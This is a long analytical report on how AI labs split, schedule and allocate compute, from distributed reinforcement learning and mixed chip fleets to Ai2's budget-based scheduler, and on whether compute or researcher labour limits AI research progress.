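Reinforcement learning is easier to split because the chips that generate attempts don't need to exchange gradients. They need a recent copy of the model, and they send back text, which takes very little bandwidth. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could deliver the 1.5-trillion-parameter model in four minutes. That delay is tolerable because the attempts can come from a slightly outdated model.

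The startup Prime Intellect used this approach to train a 32-billion-parameter model, and more than 800 machines or groups of machines generated the attempts. According to Epoch AI, the chips generating attempts provided four times as much compute as those doing the training. Labs could therefore use scattered sites for much of their reinforcement learning even if they kept pretraining in one place.

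### Why a run usually stays on one kind of chip

Different kinds of chip work at different speeds, so in ordinary training the faster ones would keep waiting for the slowest. Giving faster chips more work helps, but the lab also has to allow for differences in memory. The chips may need different software even to exchange data. They can also round numbers differently, so engineers can't find a faulty chip by checking whether its answers exactly match those of another kind.

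Low-communication training makes it easier to mix kinds of chip because each site can use its own. Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model this way on eight groups of chips, four from each of two TPU generations. The chips did useful work only 84% of the time when every group waited for the slowest. Removing the wait raised that to 100% but lowered the average score on text benchmarks from 54.4% to 51.4%. A short grace period for slower groups raised the score to 55.3% without leaving any chips idle.

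Chips from different makers can also share a run. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia system when the two makers' chips exchange data directly. The models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a frontier run needs far more communication, so 98% is probably close to a best case. *H2* (Tang and Pei, 2025) describes training a 100-billion-parameter model on more than 1,000 chips of several kinds, up to 16% faster than baselines that each used one kind of chip. Neither paper's results come from a cluster anywhere near 100,000 chips.

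### Sending different jobs to different chips

A lab can get most of the benefit of having several kinds of chip without combining them in one training run. It can train one model on TPUs, run experiments on Nvidia chips and serve customers on Trainium, though it still has to make its software work well on each. *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026) describes what this involves for a single model. The Nvidia version uses PyTorch, while the TPU version uses JAX, which compiles the program before running it and has to recompile whenever the size of the data changes. Engineers also have to specify how to divide the model among the chips, and some ways that look natural fail. Jouppi and colleagues explain that Google reduces this work for its own chips by keeping the basic TPU design stable across generations.

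Anthropic has built what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer" to decide which jobs run on Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia chips and AMD chips. Forlini reports that the layer took "years of significant investment" and lowers costs. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, so a 1% saving would have been worth $56 million in that quarter. A smaller developer might never save enough to recover the cost of supporting four kinds of chip.

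A lab with several kinds of chip can't use its whole fleet for one large pretraining run if that run is confined to one kind. Epoch AI assumed that about half of Anthropic's power at the end of 2025 went to Trainium2 chips. On that assumption, such a run could have used only around half of Anthropic's power, even if the company had stopped serving customers and running experiments.

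## Who gets the chips inside a lab?

A lab almost never gives all its chips to one training run. On an ordinary day it needs chips for its researchers' many experiments, for answering customers' queries, and perhaps for one or two large training runs. The total demand exceeds the lab's supply, so someone has to turn requests down.

Dividing chips among teams is hard because nobody knows the value of an experiment until it has run. The researchers who propose it have the best idea of how urgent it is and how many chips it needs, but they also have a reason to exaggerate because they want it to go ahead. Managers can compare projects but know less about each one. The rules for sharing chips therefore have to work even when every team overstates its needs.

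### What went wrong at Ai2

Frontier labs have said little about their rules for allocating chips. The most useful technical account is *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, published in October 2026 by Ai2, a non-profit research institute far smaller than any of them. About 150 researchers there share thousands of Nvidia chips, in clusters of 88 to 1,024, for work on language models, robotics and AI agents for science. Like the larger labs, Ai2 is short of chips, and at any moment its researchers have asked for two to three times as many as are available.

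Ai2 used to rely on a scheduler that ranked jobs by priority. A scheduler is a program that decides which waiting job gets chips next, and Ai2's could also preempt a job, which means stopping it to make room for another. Each team could protect its jobs from preemption up to a fixed number of chips, and could use idle chips beyond that limit at the risk of losing them.

There was no penalty for marking a job as high priority, so everyone had a reason to do it. Eventually every job that ran was marked high, and lower-priority jobs got no chips. Researchers couldn't get chips quickly enough to fix bugs, so some ran jobs that did nothing to hold chips until they needed them. When a machine running a protected job needed maintenance, the on-call engineers had to negotiate a shutdown with the job's owner. These negotiations took up most of the time the engineers spent on support requests.

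Ai2 first responded by tightening control over priorities, then by giving important projects their own chips. That ended the competition but wasted chips, because research teams use them in bursts. One team's chips could sit idle while it prepared its next experiment, even when another team was waiting for chips.

Empty jobs are easy to miss in the usual statistics, because the chips they hold count as occupied. Ai2 therefore tracks four things separately: whether chips are healthy, whether a job holds them, whether the most valuable jobs get them, and how much of the chips' capacity each job uses. Rewarding teams for keeping their chips busy doesn't solve the problem. Ai2 repeats a story from a 2011 paper by Ghodsi and colleagues, in which users at a search company added infinite loops to their code because only those who could guarantee high utilisation were given dedicated machines.

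### Budgets of chip time

Ai2's new system replaces priorities with budgets. Leaders decide in advance what share of the chip time each research effort should get, and managers divide each share among their projects and researchers. The scheduler orders jobs according to these shares. Ai2 reasons that nobody can predict when a team will need chips, because that depends on experimental results, but leaders can decide beforehand which efforts matter most.

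A budget also gives researchers less reason to exaggerate, because each hour a team uses on one experiment is an hour it can't use on another. The team has to rank its own jobs, which it can do better than management can, and any empty job it runs uses up its own budget.

Suppose three teams share 1,000 chips. Management gives the pretraining team 50% of the chip time, the robotics team 30% and the agents team 20%. In the first week, the robotics team has nothing ready to run. If each team had its own chips, the robotics team's 300 would sit idle all week, wasting 50,400 chip-hours. With fair shares, the other two teams divide the spare chips in proportion to their budgets, so the pretraining team gets 714 chips in all and the agents team gets 286.

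In the second week, all three teams have more work than they can run. A scheduler that used only the current week's data would give them 500, 300 and 200 chips, and the robotics team would never get back the time it gave up. A scheduler that also counts past use can make each team's two-week total match its budget. The robotics team's budget is 30% of the two-week total of 336,000 chip-hours, or 100,800 chip-hours, which it can use in one week on 600 chips.

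| Team | Budget | Chips in week 1 | Chips in week 2 | Chip-hours over two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 50% | 714 | 286 | 168,000 |
| Robotics | 30% | 0 | 600 | 100,800 |
| Agents | 20% | 286 | 114 | 67,200 |

In a hierarchical system, the same rule applies inside each team. If the head of pretraining splits the team's half of the cluster 60–40 between a data project and a design project, the projects get 30% and 20% of the whole cluster. When the data project has nothing to run, its time goes to the design project before the robotics or agents team.

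NVIDIA offers a similar method called time-based fair share. It explains that if a scheduler doesn't track past use, one team can run job after job while another with the same priority and entitlement waits indefinitely. But if the scheduler made up for all of a team's unused share, then after three weeks away the robotics team in the example would be entitled to 1,200 chips in the fourth week, more than the 1,000 that exist. A scheduler can avoid this by giving less weight to older use. NVIDIA's version also adjusts only a team's claim on spare chips, not its guaranteed quota.

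A budget of chip-hours suits large jobs better than a fixed number of chips. In the second week, the team's 286 chips are too few for a pretraining job that needs 512, but its 48,000 chip-hours would run that job at full size for about 94 hours. The scheduler can arrange this by time-slicing, in which a job runs for a set period, saves a checkpoint and gives up its chips to the next job. Ai2 calls its version a time-slicing "contract". The method works only if researchers write jobs that can stop and resume cleanly.

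Longer slices waste less time on restarts. If each stop and restart takes ten minutes, a job loses a sixth of its time with one-hour slices but only 2% with eight-hour slices. With long slices, however, a researcher who needs a few chips right now to fix a bug again has to wait.

Leaders can't learn from a budget what the research is worth, and teams can still exaggerate when leaders set the shares. Ai2 claims only to have moved the argument from case-by-case decisions to an open budgeting process, which seems a real improvement. Open budgeting would also make it easier to check whether a lab had kept a promise such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give a safety team a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. But an unexpected result may deserve far more chips than its budget allows, so somebody needs the power to change the shares.

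### Borrowing and preemption

A lab can also guarantee each team a quota of chips and let teams borrow idle ones from one another. Runway, which develops video-generation models, does this on clusters that run multi-week pretraining jobs, short experiments and live services for customers. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) explains that each team has reserved capacity for critical work, and jobs from a shared queue run on whatever is idle. When a team wants its chips back, the scheduler preempts the borrower's job.

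Runway reports that this raised GPU utilisation by more than 20 percentage points. The figure probably measures the share of time chips were in use rather than the share of peak arithmetic they achieved, so it isn't comparable with the 35% in the training example. If so, a 20-point gain on 1,000 chips would be like adding 200 fully used chips.

When a job running on borrowed chips is preempted, it loses the work it has done since its last checkpoint. If the scheduler admits too many of these jobs, it soon has to evict them, and if it admits too few, chips stay idle. *GFS* (2025), a paper on clusters that mix high-priority jobs with evictable ones, argues that a scheduler therefore needs good forecasts of how many chips the high-priority jobs will need. It criticises existing schedulers for fixing the quota of evictable jobs in advance instead of adjusting it as demand and eviction rates change.

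Mixed fleets make fair sharing even harder. Ai2 has H100s, B200s and B300s, and a B300 does far more arithmetic per hour than an H100, so teams given equal chip-hours could get very different amounts of compute. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mix at Alibaba, whose clusters run older kinds of neural network as well as generative AI. A lab could measure each team's usage in H100-equivalents, but that would still misjudge jobs that depend mainly on memory.

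### How OpenAI assigns its chips

OpenAI's executives have described a hierarchy much like Ai2's, with more room for personal judgement. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said in an October 2025 interview that Sam Altman and Fidji Simo, then head of the applications business, decided how to split compute between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research divided the research share. A small team then handled individual requests, mostly by finding projects that were winding down and reassigning their chips. Brockman called the process painful because so many of the pitched ideas were good.

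Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said later that year that he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, ranked about 300 projects every month or two to decide which should get compute. Ranking them this often lets the two respond to new results much faster than an annual budget would. But two people can't know 300 projects well, so they have to rely heavily on what the teams tell them.

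These are the company's own descriptions, and they don't include the number of chips any team received. OpenAI's decision to close Sora, its video app, was more visible. It announced the closure in March 2026, less than six months after launching the app. Press accounts linked the closure to OpenAI's need for more chips to run coding tools and develop new models. Sora's early popularity had also faded, so the shortage of compute may not have been the only reason.

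### What Google says about its priorities

Google has to divide its chips among Google DeepMind, outside cloud customers, and products such as search and advertising. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the company's July 2026 earnings call that the "first priority" was having what Google needs to compete at the frontier of AI development, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*. The cloud business was using its TPUs and GPUs mainly to serve Google's own models. For customers who wanted the chips themselves, Google was increasingly looking to put TPUs in other companies' data centres.

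In an interview published on 20 October, Pichai said that Google allocates compute to DeepMind's research and frontier models first, then plans for its other businesses. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports that he described this as "forgoing short-term revenues". Google Cloud had revenue of $24.8 billion in the second quarter and a backlog of $514 billion, so the forgone revenue could be large. Pichai didn't estimate it or disclose how much compute goes to research.

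Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment* notes that Pichai has also said half of Google's capital investment goes towards the cloud business. This is compatible with DeepMind having first call on compute, because DeepMind may need less than half. Many of the cloud division's chips also run Gemini models that DeepMind built, and Epoch AI counts those chips as DeepMind's in its estimate that DeepMind has the use of 46% of Google's running chips.

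DeepMind also can't easily use its priority to get chips that Google has already promised to someone else. Google plans capacity two to three years ahead, and Pichai said the supply available in 2026 reflects choices made in 2024. The cloud division's plans account for existing commitments, including Anthropic's long contract. DeepMind's priority therefore probably matters most when Google plans new capacity or has chips that no customer has booked.

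### Disputes and departures at Google

Press accounts describe a less orderly process. In August 2026 Reuters reported tension between Google Cloud and DeepMind over the allocation of TPUs. *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) cites one source as saying that senior cloud leaders expected the tension to ease after Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced Demis Hassabis as head of DeepMind that month. Kavukcuoglu was already responsible for putting Gemini into products across the company. Two months later Pichai said publicly that DeepMind comes first, which gave cloud leaders little reason to expect more chips.

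One source in the same report said Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who no longer holds an executive title, used the implicit power of a founder to push resources towards particular areas, such as AI that improves itself without human intervention. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about Brin's involvement. An informal intervention like this may get resources to a promising idea quickly, but it also makes any official budget less reliable for the teams that lose chips.

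The best-known dispute concerns Noam Shazeer, a senior AI researcher whom Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back from a startup in 2024. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams in a note that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. This account comes from *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report of 9 October. OpenAI's leadership publicly confirmed the move in June and said that Shazeer would research methods of building models, according to *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026).

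The timing suggests that the cut contributed to Shazeer's departure but doesn't prove it. He may have had other reasons to leave, and the cut affected one of several teams. Shazeer's seniority didn't guarantee him compute, even though he co-led Gemini, the project Google says it puts first. DeepMind's claim to chips ahead of the cloud business doesn't determine which of DeepMind's own teams gets them.

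Google may also have been right to make the cut if the other project was more valuable, even if the company lost a leading researcher as a result. Outsiders don't know what Shazeer's team was working on or what replaced it. But a lab that reallocates compute risks losing people, and that risk gives researchers with attractive offers elsewhere more bargaining power than a scheduler would.

### Moving chips between research and customers

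When customer demand jumps, a lab can try to take chips from research, and it can return them when demand falls, but opinions differ on how much labs do this. On the podcast ChinaTalk, the compute researcher Lennart Heim argued that more compute for research means less for deployment, and wondered whether labs ran experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. An anonymous reader replied that the two don't trade off so flexibly. The reader said each research team at a top lab gets a compute budget in advance and queues enough experiments to use nearly all of it.

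DeepSeek, the Chinese lab, does roughly what Heim imagined. In an early 2025 account of how it served its V3 and R1 models, it said it used all its inference servers during the day and moved some of them to research and training at night. Over one 24-hour period, it used up to 278 servers for customers and 227 on average, with eight chips in each. That left an average of about 50 servers, or 400 chips, free for other work. This is 18% of the peak, a useful gain for a small lab. A lab with customers all over the world would probably gain less, because its demand would vary less over the day.

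OpenAI has moved chips in the other direction, from research to products. Brockman said in late 2025 that the company did this to meet demand after it launched a new image generator in ChatGPT that March, and he described it as sacrificing the future for the present. This is strong evidence that a frontier lab can shift a meaningful amount of compute within days or weeks.

New models can bring demand on that scale suddenly. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in autumn 2026, processed 25 trillion tokens in its first 72 hours, three times as many as Gemini 3.0 had, according to 龙 in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*. That is about 96 million tokens a second, or 8% of the 1.2 billion a second that Google was processing across all its models earlier in the year. The net increase was smaller, because some of those users must have switched from older Gemini models, which would have freed chips. A lab can't build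 a data centre quickly enough to meet a jump like this, so it has to use spare chips, rent more or take some from research.

The reader's objection is still a good one, because if research teams always have a full queue, every chip that goes to customers stops an experiment. A lab can still make the swap, but the lost research is easy to overlook because it may not matter for months, while the revenue from customers appears immediately.

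Moving chips from serving customers to research is also harder than the reverse. A lab can serve customers from almost any research cluster with suitable software and memory, but it can't do a large pretraining run on chips that have to go back to serving customers every morning. Those chips can still run small experiments or generate synthetic data and reinforcement learning attempts, all of which can stop and restart with little lost work.

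Labs may be unable to move some chips, such as those that cloud companies use to serve a lab's models to their own customers. Anthropic's spending also suggests that there are limits to moving chips within a lab. It relied heavily on expensive short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, even though most of its compute earlier that year had gone to research and development. Google also leased short-term capacity to help some of its customers. Both companies could probably have taken more chips from research but chose to pay extra.

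## Does the supply of compute decide which research gets done?

Research teams at the large labs usually have more experiments waiting than they have chips to run. Labs try to run their most promising experiments first, so the ones still waiting are probably worth less, and the backlog alone doesn't show that more chips would speed up research much.

The claim that compute decides research implies that a lab with more chips and the same staff would make progress much faster, and that it would also pursue different ideas. The evidence on speed is better than the evidence on which ideas labs pursue, though it conflicts.

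### Compute and labour as inputs

Economists treat research as a kind of production, with compute and researchers' labour as its inputs. The important question is how easily one can replace the other, which they measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab short of chips can make up for it with more or better researchers. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour soon stops helping. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the standard formula:

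effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and labour grows tenfold while compute stays fixed. For σ = 0.5 and σ = 2, the formula gives:

σ = 0.5: effort = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8

σ = 2: effort = (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² = 4.3

| Labour, with compute fixed | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2 |
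|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, adding labour can at most double the lab's research effort. With equal weights, the same figures apply to a lab that gets ten times the chips and keeps the same staff. If the two inputs are strong complements, extra chips alone also bring limited gains, because the staff can't design and interpret enough good experiments to use them.

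Effort then has to turn into better algorithms:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × effort^λ

A is the quality of the lab's algorithms and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find. If λ is below 1, people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, ten times the labour makes progress only 1.35 times as fast at σ = 0.5 and 2.1 times as fast at σ = 2.

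Whitfill and Wu built this model to study a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. If σ is above 1, that can happen as long as φ + λ is above 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed compute limits effort, and an explosion requires φ to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ that high implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI's help.

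### What the labs' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that labs keep their costs down by using more of whichever input gets cheaper. If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages, a σ of 1 means that labs respond with about 10% more compute per researcher, and a σ of 2 means about 20% more.

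Their first estimate of the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. For the second, they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it used for training. This gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without more experiments.

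An invented example shows how the same behaviour can produce both answers. Over several years, compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, while a lab's largest training run and its research compute per researcher both grow 100-fold. Measured in raw compute, σ is 2, because a tenfold fall in price led to a hundredfold rise in use per researcher. But each near-frontier experiment now needs 100 times as much compute, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. The lab still runs as many experiments per researcher as before, so σ is 0 when measured in experiments.

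The second estimate has a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Any other constant fraction would give the same σ, but assuming the fraction never changed affects the estimate because it holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, leaving headcount as the only input that can vary. Whitfill and Wu concede that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

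The first estimate has problems as well. Controlling for the size of training runs changes σ completely, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right input. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but with a different measure of compute prices the first estimate drops to 0.89, below the threshold. The headcounts also include staff who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

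Labs also changed their inputs for reasons other than price. They grew quickly in these years because investors funded the training of larger models, which would have raised compute per researcher even if the price of compute had stayed the same. The estimates are too fragile to settle the value of σ, but they do show that the answer depends heavily on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models.

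### How large does an experiment have to be?

Some argue for large experiments because certain problems and benefits appear only at large scale, and researchers can't discover them by thinking harder. Suppose a serious test takes 1% as much compute as the final training run, and a lab has enough research compute for 100 tests a quarter. Hiring a thousand more researchers wouldn't let it run any more tests. If the lab then makes its final run ten times larger without adding research compute, each test also becomes ten times larger, and the lab can run only ten a quarter.

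One reply is that experiments can be much smaller. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But predicting how one method will scale is easier than finding out whether a new method will work. In Whitfill and Wu's model, learning from smaller experiments gives the lab a one-off gain but doesn't change σ unless researchers keep getting better at it.

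Better selection of which ideas to test could help more. If 5 of the lab's 100 tests succeed, having ten times as many ideas of the same quality will still produce only 5 successes from 100 tests. But if better judgement raises the success rate to 15%, the lab gets three times as many improvements from the same chips. Perfect judgement would give it 20 times as many. Labour could therefore help far more than the twofold limit at σ = 0.5 suggests, though nobody knows how well a researcher could predict results without running the tests.

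More efficient training methods help less than they seem to, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier runs in the same proportion. If a lab uses the freed compute to train a larger model, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. It can run more only if it gives the final run less compute than it otherwise would have. Engineers can also reduce the time that chips sit idle between experiments. If they raised utilisation in experiments from 15% to 30%, the lab could run twice as many. Labour can replace chips in this way, but only until utilisation reaches 100%.

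History doesn't settle the argument either. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. If the number of these experiments were the main limit on progress, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but there is no clear sign that it did. However, individual labs also increased their research budgets. A lab that went from spending $1 million on a model to spending $100 million could have run 500 tests at a thousandth of the model's size in both cases, if it spent half as much on the tests as on the main run. Large experiments may therefore have been necessary all along, and labs may have bought enough compute to keep running them.

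### What researchers report

In 2023 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a survey of more than 400 AI researchers, *The Main Resource is the Human*. More respondents named talent than compute as a limit on their choice of projects. But few AI researchers train frontier models, so the survey is weak evidence about the labs with the largest training runs.

OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, have said they have more good ideas than they have the chips to pursue. They see more of the rejected projects than anyone else, but they were raising money for data centres at the time, which gave them a reason to emphasise the shortage.

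Technical workers' estimates of how much AI helps them give some idea of how quickly the labour input is growing. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. Even if the estimates are accurate, they only measure the value of each person's work. A lab whose staff became twice as productive could still have to wait for the same number of chips.

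### Efficiency or safe bets?

A shortage of compute might make a lab's research more inventive, because the lab has to find methods that use less, or more cautious, because it has little compute to spare for experiments that fail.

DeepSeek is the usual example of the first. Most labs that trained models by reinforcement learning used a second large model to predict how well each attempt would score. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, drops the second model and compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If four attempts score 0, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.25, and training pushes the model towards the last one. Another DeepSeek technique, multi-head latent attention, compresses what a model stores about earlier text, so long prompts use less memory. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used 4e24 FLOP of training compute,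 compared with a speculative 4e25 for OpenAI's o1.

Epoch AI suggests that being short of compute encourages labs to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while frontier labs keep to proven methods because a failed run costs them more. The second claim is doubtful, because a failed run costs a rich lab more dollars but not necessarily a larger share of its budget. Suppose each risky project takes 5 units of compute and has an independent 20% chance of success. A lab with 100 units can try 20 projects and has a 99% chance that at least one works. A lab with 5 units can try only one, which has an 80% chance of failing.

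A shortage of compute can make a lab either more cautious or more willing to take that gamble, depending on what the lab needs. If it has to please customers this year, it should prefer small, reliable improvements. If it wants to overtake a rival with ten times as much compute, small improvements won't be enough, because the rival can make them too.

Rich labs also have plenty of reason to be efficient. A method that cut development costs by 10% would have saved OpenAI about $790 million in 2025, and MiniMax about $14 million in the first nine months of that year. Unlike MiniMax, OpenAI could also buy more chips.

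Epoch AI points out that two of the richer labs, Google and OpenAI, developed the Transformer (the network design behind modern language models), scaling laws and the first reasoning models. It attributes this partly to their being able to afford more experiments and partly to their being able to hire better researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Because richer labs have both advantages, it is hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of money.

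The clearest effect of scarcity may be that it encourages labs to learn from other labs' models. A lab can train a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs with only about 4 billion tokens, a tiny amount next to pretraining. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, with smaller models that had learned from its outputs:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (maths problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
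|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small models kept most of R1's ability in maths but lost much of its ability in science. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of skills, this approach cuts the compute a lab needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. The approach also can't put a lab ahead of the one it is learning from, so a lab that relies on it has more or less chosen to follow other labs.

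### Methods that pay off only at scale

A lab with little compute can't benefit from some methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They tested important innovations in small models, which accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and reviewed other work, which accounted for a further gain of less than tenfold. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with Transformers, whose advantage grew as models got larger.

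But a lab doesn't always need large models to discover such a method. In 2017 Google's researchers trained the larger of the two original Transformers on eight chips in three and a half days, and it translated better than competing models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, but it was visible at a size that a university could afford.

Stronger evidence comes from a method that had no benefit in small models. In 2022 Wei and colleagues at Google found that prompting a model to write out its reasoning step by step improved its answers only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. A lab limited to small models would have concluded that the idea didn't work. Three years later, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% on MATH by reasoning this way, after being trained on the outputs of the much larger R1. Researchers needed large models to discover the method, even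 though small models could later use it.

This supports a limited version of the claim that compute decides the direction of research. Compute determines which methods a lab can discover first and, for methods like the Transformer, how much the lab gains from them. It has less effect on what the lab works on later, because ideas spread. But even a rich lab can find some directions too expensive, as OpenAI probably did when it chose a smaller model for GPT-5.

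### When AI does the research

AI systems can now do some of the work of researchers, so labs can add labour much faster than by hiring. But this labour also needs chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers is the compute available for running them, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms and divided by the compute each one needs. If a lab's total compute is fixed, running more AI researchers means running fewer experiments, until better algorithms let each researcher run on less compute.

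Suppose AI agents do all of a lab's research, and the lab starts with 10% of its research chips running the agents and 90% running experiments. With equal weights in the formula, moving chips from experiments to agents changes research effort as follows:

| Share of chips running agents | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.23 | 1.39 |
| 40% | 1.14 | 1.98 |
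| 80% | 0.43 | 2.72 |

If agents and experiments are substitutes, a lab should give most of its chips to agents. If they are complements, a lab that does this will soon have too many agents waiting for too few experiments. Labs could learn a lot about σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, by trying different splits of compute. Anthropic's one-week estimate of the compute used in AI-driven research doesn't separate the agents from the experiments they ran.

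Google's experience suggests that AI can do much more of a lab's work without much effect on overall progress. AI's share of new code at the company rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Yet Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* concluded in October 2026 that AI research and development as a whole had not accelerated significantly. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Google attributed Argon's above-trend capability score to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

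For example, suppose writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project, waiting for experiments takes 40% and everything else takes 30%. Engineers at Google working with AI completed one complex code migration six times as fast as a year earlier. If all coding sped up by that much, the project would still take 75% as long as before. Even if coding took no time, the project would take 70% as long.

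Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more optimistic account in an interview with the Financial Times on 29 November. He said AI's help in building new models was a major factor in both their quality and their faster release (Faisal 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November. Both accounts could be true if AI helped mainly with the later models, or if it helped Google release models more often without making the best ones improve faster. Kavukcuoglu also had a commercial reason to be optimistic. The October assessment is better evidence about the overall pace, though it may already be out of date.

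Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the compute for developing the next Gemini models. If so, AI systems are beginning to help choose which experiments run, which could get more out of a fixed number of chips.

At Anthropic, the evidence for acceleration is stronger. In August 2026, METR (2026) still found it puzzling that AI's successes at optimisation problems hadn't visibly sped up overall progress. In November, it published an investigation conducted with access to Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR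 observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders can't check that last finding, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, because labour had sped up while the growth of compute had not. The doubling clearly counts against an elasticity near zero, but it doesn't rule out 0.5, at which unlimited labour could at most double research effort. Davidson also considers a later bottleneck plausible. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, expects one because faster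 engineers still need cluster time to test their ideas.

The size of the speed-up is weak evidence about σ unless we know how much work researchers duplicate. According to O'Shei, Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain in productivity. If labour really grew twelvefold and progress only doubled, the formula with equal weights gives a σ of about 0.55 when λ is 1 and about 1.2 when λ is 0.5. The same observation is therefore consistent with labour and compute being either complements or substitutes, and the twelvefold figure is only an impression.

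Growth in Anthropic's own compute may also explain some of the faster progress. Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute grew nearly sixfold in 2025, and much of the new capacity may have arrived late in the year, around the time the faster progress began. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration requires a doubling that could plausibly be explained by AI rather than by faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. METR saw Anthropic's internal compute data, so its judgement that AI was the main cause deserves some weight, but the public evidence isn't enough to separate the effect of AI from the effect of more compute.

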